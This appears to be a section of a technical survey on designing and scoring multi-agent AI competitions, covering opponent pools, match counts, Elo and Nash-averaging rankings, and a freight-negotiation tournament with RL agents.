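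The Ladder limits only what an entrant learns from published scores. An organiser who applied it to an archive would also have to withhold replays and individual results for the opponents that decide the ranking. Splitting the archive would be simpler. Developers could test freely against one part, and the organisers could run each finished policy once against the other. Each author's programs should all go in the same part, since otherwise a developer might practise against version three of a program and then meet version four in the part meant to be unseen. A policy's rating might also fall in the second part because the opponents there are stronger, so the organisers would need to compare its drop with the drops of policies that had trained on neither part.

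## How the formats compare on accuracy and participation

The table compares the cases on six points that affect how accurate a ranking can be and how many people take part. "Partly" hidden means entrants could watch or play against an opponent before the final but never had its code.

| Case | Who builds the opponents | Hidden from entrants? | Sides per match | Matches per entry | Delay before feedback | Working entries |
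|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural MMO, IJCAI 2022, PvE | Organisers | Stage 1 no, stages 2 and 3 partly | 16 | 10 per evaluation | About 10 minutes | 111 submitted |
| Neural MMO, IJCAI 2022, PvP | Entrants | Partly | 16 | About 1,000 in the final's first stage | A week | 48 qualified |
| Neural MMO, NeurIPS 2022, PvP | Entrants | Partly | 16 | About 2,000 in the final's first round | A day | 1,651 submissions |
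| Neural MMO, NeurIPS 2023 final | Entrants | Mostly | 9 policies | 1,800 | None before the final | 9 |
| Pommerman, December 2018 | Entrants | Mostly | 2 | 2 or more | None before the event | 25 |
| Google Research Football, 2020 | Entrants | No, recordings were public | 2 | Varied | Continuous | 1,141 teams |
| PokéAgent, 2025 | Entrants and organisers | Partly | 2 | 250 or more for most qualifiers | Continuous | Perhaps 80 or more |
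| Generals.io, 2026 | The public | Mostly | 2 | 1,147 | Not used, policy frozen | 1, against 173 accounts |
| Melting Pot, 2023 final | Organisers | Yes, for 39 of 51 scenarios | 7 to 16 players | 4,080 | None on those 39 | 23 |
| Poker, 2008 limit event | Entrants | Mostly | 2 | 480,000 hands | After the event | 9 |
| MindGames, 2025 final | Entrants | Partly | 2 or 3 | At least 30 or 50 per game | Continuous on the earlier ladder | 41 to 55 agents per game |
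| Tsinghua archive, 2026 | Past entrants | Partly | 2 | The whole archive, up to 16 times | On request | 44 to 323 archived programs per game |

When a contest uses the same opponents for feedback and for the final test, fast feedback exposes entrants to opponents that are meant to be unseen. The competitions with mostly hidden opponents gave little or no feedback on them before the final, and their finals had between 9 and 25 entries. The football ladder, with its public recordings, had 1,141 teams. This is only weak evidence of a trade-off between accuracy and participation, because the contests also differed in game, year, prizes and publicity.

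### How many matches a ranking needs

Repeatability is mostly a matter of arithmetic. If an entry wins a share $p$ of its matches in the long run, and the matches are independent, its observed win rate after $n$ matches has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For an entry that wins half its matches, the standard error of the measured win rate is 16 percentage points after 10 matches, 5 after 100 and 1.6 after 1,000. An organiser who wants ten times the precision has to run a hundred times as many matches.

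Ratings are no cheaper. *CoArena* (2026), which describes a platform that rates computer-use agents and multi-agent systems through head-to-head battles, works out the best case for two agents that play only each other. The 95% margin of error on the Elo difference between them is at least

$$1.96 \times \frac{400}{\ln 10} \times \frac{2}{\sqrt{n}} \approx \frac{681}{\sqrt{n}},$$

or about 68 points after 100 games and 22 after 1,000. The platform withholds a newcomer's fitted rating until it has played 30 battles, at which point the same formula still gives a margin of at least 124 points. It then publishes an interval and a range of possible ranks along with the rating, which is a good habit for any leaderboard.

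A full round robin of $N$ entries has $N(N-1)/2$ pairings, which is 36 for the nine poker programs of 2008, 300 for Pommerman's 25 teams and 650,370 for the 1,141 football teams. A small competition can therefore play many games for every pair, as in the re-run of Pommerman's leading teams, while a large ladder has to leave most pairs unplayed.

A sixteen-team match ranks all sixteen teams, so it compares 120 pairs. In the IJCAI final, about 3,000 such matches were probably enough for any two entries to meet about 320 times. If the compute needed for a match is proportional to the number of policies it runs, the same compute would allow 24,000 two-sided matches of the same length, or only about 21 per pair.

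Each of those 320 meetings gives less information than a two-sided match, however, because fourteen other teams affect the result. A team that starts badly may finish below all fifteen rivals, so one piece of bad luck can count as fifteen losses. It is also hard to identify which rivals an entry struggles against. An entry of average strength would have a Top 1 Ratio of about 6.25%. The difference between its ratio in the 320 matches that include a particular rival and its ratio in the other 680 has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, so the rival would have to cut the ratio roughly in half before the effect stood out. About two of the 47 rivals would appear to have some effect by luck alone.

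The number of matches needed also depends on the game. *SocialGym* (2026), a study of language models playing 18 competitive games, recalculated each game's ranking from resampled results. In 17 games, the typical resampled ranking had a correlation of at least 0.90 with the full ranking, where 1 means the same order. In the other game, Dead Last, the correlation was 0.66.

### How the ranking depends on the opponent mix

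Extra matches do nothing for validity. Suppose that opponents come in two types, X and Y. Policy A wins 90% of its matches against X and 30% against Y, while policy B wins 60% against both. If $x$ is the share of type X in the pool, the average win rates are

$$W_A = 0.9x + 0.3(1-x) = 0.3 + 0.6x, \qquad W_B = 0.6.$$

| Pool | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Half X, half Y | 60% | 60% |
| 80% X, 20% Y | 78% | 60% |
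| 20% X, 80% Y | 42% | 60% |

If each policy played 1,000 matches in the pool with 80% X, A would lead by 18 points with a standard error of about 2. That lead would pass any significance test, but the ranking would be reversed for anyone who expects to face mostly Y.

In PvE the organisers choose $x$, while in PvP it depends on who happens to enter.

#### Why TrueSkill does not solve this

TrueSkill corrects for opponents' strength but not their type. Suppose X and Y players beat each other half the time and make up nearly the whole pool. They then get about the same rating, and TrueSkill has no way to record that A does well against one type and badly against the other.

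In Elo, a win rate of 78% against opponents who all have the same rating puts A 220 points above them, and a win rate of 42% puts it 56 points below them. B is 70 points above them in both pools, so it ranks below A in one pool and above A in the other. TrueSkill uses a slightly different curve but also rates skill on a single scale, so the order of A and B reverses there too.

Holding the opponents' ratings fixed doesn't help either. Yang and colleagues did this for the Tsinghua archive, where a program's rating $\hat{r}$ is the solution of

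$$\sum_m p(\hat{r}, r_{j(m)}) + p(\hat{r}, \bar{r}) = \sum_m s_m + \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

Here $s_m$ is the program's score in match $m$ (1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss), and $p(\hat{r}, r_{j(m)})$ is the score Elo predicts against that match's opponent. The extra term on each side adds one imaginary draw against an opponent with the pool's average rating $\bar{r}$, which keeps the rating finite for a program that wins every match. Because the equation uses only the total of the program's results, two programs that play the same schedule and get the same total score receive the same rating, even if they beat completely different opponents.

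Adding copies of an opponent also changes the mix of opponents, which can change Elo predictions. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three agents and no cycle. Agent P beats Q 55% of the time, Q beats S 52% of the time, and P beats S 90% of the time. If each enters once, the fitted Elo ratings predict that P beats S about 78% of the time. With ten copies of Q, the prediction falls to about 63%, although no agent plays differently.

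In *SocialGym*, a model's Elo rating depended little on which opponents it faced. Elo predicted models' win rates against different groups of opponents to within 2 percentage points in 21 of 25 cases. Fitting the ratings separately against each group changed a model's rating by 8 Elo points on average, or about one percentage point of win rate in a match between equals. However, all of the players were language models, and a group average can hide a bad result against one member of the group. The errors would be much larger in a pool that included adversaries like those trained to beat KataGo.

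### Nash averaging and its alternatives

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed two remedies. The simpler one, multidimensional Elo, gives each agent two extra numbers, $c_{i1}$ and $c_{i2}$, and predicts that agent $i$ beats agent $j$ with probability

$$\hat{p}_{ij} = \sigma\left(r_i - r_j + c_{i1}c_{j2} - c_{i2}c_{j1}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and the ratings $r$ are on a suitable scale. The extra terms can represent a cycle. For the cycle among two versions of AlphaGo and Zen, the method's predictions were within about 5 percentage points of the true win rates. It improves the predictions for individual pairings, but Lanctot and colleagues point out that copies of an agent can still distort it.

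The more ambitious remedy, Nash averaging, derives the opponent mix from the results themselves instead of from how many agents of each type have entered:

1. Convert every win probability into log-odds, $A_{ij} = \ln\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}}$, so that 0 means an even match and a positive number means that $i$ is the favourite.
2. Imagine two people who each choose a mixture of agents and send one agent, drawn at random from that mixture, to play the other person's.
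3. Find a mixture that no other mixture beats on average. This is a Nash equilibrium. If there are several, take the one that spreads its weight most evenly.
4. Rate each agent by its average log-odds against that mixture.

If rock-paper-scissors has a second copy of paper, a plain average ranks scissors first and rock last, although no choice is better than another. Nash averaging gives rock and scissors a third of the weight each and splits the remaining third between the two copies of paper, so all four get the same score.

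Suppose policies A and B are evenly matched, and X and Y are too. The mixture that nobody beats is then about 32% A and 68% B, with no X or Y because B beats both. The method rates A, B and Y at 0 and X at −0.99. Its strength is that these ratings stay the same whether the pool contains one X or a hundred. But it also rates A and B equally even though they do differently against Y, which is the difference an organiser would care about.

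#### Objections

Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that their method is only as good as the data and that users cannot choose the weights themselves, though they may have good reasons to prefer different ones. The equilibrium can also change sharply when the results barely change.

In one of their examples, agent 1 beats agent 2 in 82% of games, agent 2 beats agent 3 in 82%, and agents 1 and 3 are almost level. If agent 3 is very slightly ahead of agent 1, the three form a cycle and all get a rating of 0. If agent 1 is very slightly ahead, all the weight moves to agent 1, and agent 2's rating drops to about −1.5. In a real competition, chance would often decide which of two nearly equal agents came out ahead, so luck in one pairing could determine a third agent's rating.

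Lanctot and colleagues add that Nash averaging needs comparable scores, discards most of the data and is sensitive to which agents take part. When they applied it to eight agents on 54 Atari games, it put all its weight on four of the games and produced a four-way tie for first place. After they added human scores and a random player, it again put all its weight on four games, but only one was the same as before. The need for comparable scores is less of a problem when every result is a win or a loss, but it would matter in a contest like Melting Pot, where rewards differ greatly between games.

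#### Voting and ratings for many players

Lanctot and colleagues suggest treating each game or match as a voter that ranks the agents. Their preferred voting rule, maximal lotteries, finds a mixture of agents that no other mixture beats on the balance of votes. The rule doesn't need scores from different games to share a common scale, and near-copies of an agent cannot distort the result, but it counts a narrow win as much as a large one.

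The researchers tested several other voting rules on 31,049 games of Diplomacy, a seven-player board game of alliances and betrayals. Each method ranked the human players using most of the games, then predicted the finishing order in 3,000 held-out games. Copeland's rule, which ranks players by how many others they beat head to head, did significantly better than Elo. So did approval voting, which in effect counted how often a player finished in the top two or three. Borda, another standard rule, did significantly worse than Elo. Copeland's rule was the most accurate here but not the most robust, because it doesn't protect against copies. The researchers left out maximal lotteries because the table comparing all 52,958 players would have had about 2.8 billion entries (written as "million" in the paper).

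Nash averaging has a more basic problem with free-for-alls, because it only covers two-player games in which the players have opposite interests. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) offers a version for any number of players. The method draws whole line-ups at random, with probabilities set so that no player would gain on average by always using one fixed strategy instead of the one drawn. A strategy's rating is the average gain from switching to it permanently, which is never more than zero. If several sets of probabilities meet this condition, the method picks the one under which players would lose the most by switching. Adding copies of a strategy doesn't affect the ratings, which standard optimisation software can compute.

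The method is difficult to apply because it needs a result for every possible line-up, and 48 entries can form more than two trillion line-ups of sixteen. Organisers could rate a few playing styles instead, but grouping the entries by style would again be somewhat arbitrary.

For most competitions, publishing each entry's win rate against each kind of opponent would be more useful. Readers would then see that policy A wins 90% of the time against one kind and 30% against the other, while policy B wins 60% against both, and they could weight these rates to suit their purpose.

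### When rivals compete for the same partner

Two-sided matches also miss some failures that only appear when several agents compete for the same thing, and no rating system can correct for this. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, November 2026) provides the most direct evidence, from a freight-negotiation tournament. The tournament was not an open competition, since one team built all nine programs.

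Each program had two versions, one for shippers, who need goods moved, and one for carriers, who move them. A negotiation worked like this:

1. Every shipper bargained with every carrier at the same time, in separate conversations. Each side had six turns in each conversation to make an offer, accept or walk away.
2. All the agreed prices went into a matching procedure, which gave each shipper at most one carrier and each carrier at most one shipper. Shippers preferred the cheapest deal and carriers the most expensive.
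3. A carrier without a match earned nothing, even if it had agreed a price with several shippers.

The researchers ran 400 negotiations with all nine programs on both sides. They then made carriers scarce by removing two of the nine, and did the same for shippers. They removed each of the 36 possible pairs in turn and ran 12 negotiations per pair, so the design did not favour any program.

The reinforcement learning (RL) policy trained in negotiations with one opponent at a time. Its reward depended on the price it agreed, and no rival could take the deal. The table gives the share of negotiations in which the carrier version of each program got a match, and its average margin (the price minus the route's reference price, with 0 for no match) when shippers were scarce.

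| Carrier program | Balanced market | Carriers scarce | Shippers scarce | Margin with scarce shippers (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL, trained without rivals | 62% | 84% | 16% | 40.8 |
| RL2, trained with rivals | 92% | 93% | 92% | 36.4 |
| IS, a search program | 69% | 82% | 23% | 30.6 |
| OPT, an optimiser | 79% | 87% | 76% | 75.4 |
| R, fixed rules | 93% | 93% | 94% | −62.1 |

When nine carriers competed for seven shippers, RL's match rate fell to 16%. Its average margin divided by its match rate is about 250 dollars per completed deal, compared with about 146 in the balanced market, so it apparently kept its prices high while shippers found cheaper carriers. Its training had not taught it that an agreed deal could fall through. IS, which also had no model of rival carriers, did nearly as badly.

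However, a low match rate does not always mean a poor result. RL still earned slightly more per negotiation than RL2 when shippers were scarce, and came fifth of nine by margin. The rule-based program R almost always got a match because it charged so little that it lost money. R also avoided the collapse in match rate without training with rivals, so RL2's stability does not establish that such training prevents it.

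de Avila-Armenta and colleagues argue that isolated duels would have hidden RL's failure. They are very likely right, because in a duel an agreed price is a completed deal. But they did not run duels for comparison, so nobody knows how the nine programs would have ranked in them. The shipper version of RL also had no comparable collapse. When carriers were scarce it got a match 63% of the time, close to the 66% to 71% of most other shipper programs.

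#### A second failure, from mismatched inputs

RL2 trained alongside one or two rivals and received its main reward only if it won the match. It kept its match rate but made poor deals. In the balanced market, its shipper version averaged $788 in profit. The other eight averaged between $1,039 and $1,125, and each one's lead over RL2 was statistically significant.

The researchers trace this to an input that represents how the policy's other negotiations are going. In training, RL2 had only one negotiation at a time, so this input always had the same neutral value. In the tournament it had up to nine at once, but the researchers kept the input at its neutral value so that the policy would not receive numbers it had never seen. As a result, RL2 could not hold out for a better price when its other negotiations were going well. In a game they examined, its shipper version opened at about 94%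 of the highest price it could accept, and the carrier accepted at once.

This explanation is plausible but untested, since they did not retrain RL2 with a working input. The training penalties may also have contributed. On a scale where the best possible price was worth 1 point, RL2 lost 0.5 for failing to agree and 0.15 for losing the match to a rival. RL lost nothing in either case. Penalties like RL2's would favor a policy that offers generous terms quickly.

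The tournament also shows that a many-sided format does not always find significant differences between entries. Among the carrier programs, between 27 and 30 of the 36 comparisons were significant in each market. Among the shipper programs, 8 were significant in the balanced market and none when carriers were scarce. The evidence is also limited because the market was artificial, each program had only one set of settings, and all of the authors work for a company that develops freight-negotiation software.

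### What draws entrants

No case in the table varied the format while keeping the game, tools and prizes the same, so claims about how format affects participation are mostly informed guesses. The entry rates on AIcrowd don't resolve this either.

Quick feedback probably helps, but Neural MMO's entrants could learn only a limited amount from a ten-match PvE evaluation. The difference between two such results has a standard error of about 22 percentage points, and an entrant would need nearly 400 matches with each version to reliably detect an improvement from 50% to 60%. Fast evaluations are therefore good for finding crashes and large improvements, which may be what a beginner needs most.

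A live ladder can also give newcomers fast results if its matchmaking favours them. *CoArena* selects a new agent with a weight of $(n+4)^{-1/2}$, where $n$ is the number of battles it has played, so an agent with no battles has ten times the weight of one with 396.

Beginners also need opponents they can beat. Neural MMO provided these in its first PvE stage. Ladders provide them automatically by pairing entries with similar ratings, so even a weak entry soon wins about half its matches. But in a sixteen-team free-for-all with random draws, a weak team might play a hundred matches without finishing first.

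The tools and prizes that Neural MMO and MindGames offered could have attracted more participants than their choice of opponents did. Their effect on participation is easy to mistake for an effect of the format.

Computing costs affect who can take part as well as how many matches the organisers can run. PokéAgent's entrants ran their agents on their own computers, which saved the organisers money but favoured teams with good hardware. In a smaller test of language models in the negotiation study, one model with 70 billion parameters reached a deal in only 2.5% of negotiations, because it ran partly outside the memory of the researchers' single graphics card and kept exceeding the 90-second limit. It still did significantly better as a carrier than the rule-based program R, because a negotiation without a deal counted as 0 and R lost money on average. An entry can therefore outscore another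 while rarely completing a negotiation, so organisers should check that entries actually play before counting them as working.

Organisers could test the effect of format directly and fairly simply. For the first month, they could offer a random half of the people who sign up only live matches and the other half a PvE track as well, then compare how many in each group submit something. With 540 sign-ups and a submission rate of about 20%, only a difference of roughly 7 percentage points or more would be distinguishable from chance, so organisers might have to pool results from several contests. Entrants in the two groups might also share what they learned.

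### Fixed opponents first, live opponents last

A contest can avoid much of the conflict between giving entrants feedback and keeping opponents unseen by using different opponents for practice and for the final. Entrants practise against fixed opponents as often as they like. In the final they face other people's frozen entries, which are more likely to behave unexpectedly. Chen and colleagues say they added the PvE track partly to give entrants a stable reference while the PvP field kept changing.

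The fixed stage also filters entries. A round robin among all 111 Neural MMO submitters would have had 6,105 pairings, while one among the 48 that qualified has 1,128. Removing broken entries also improves accuracy, as the errors in Secret Mafia showed.

A strict qualifying filter favors policies that do well against its fixed opponents. If those opponents are all of one type, the filter eliminates some entries that would have done well against other types. The 25-point threshold at IJCAI 2022 was low enough to avoid most of this problem, but the 2023 selection of nine finalists was too strict to do so.

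A ladder followed by a frozen final is another mixture of formats. *MINDGAMES* (2026) describes its two stages as a way to separate "exploration from evaluation". The entries are frozen for the final, but the finalists may already have played each other during three months on the ladder. Testing them against unseen opponents would still require policies held back from the ladder.
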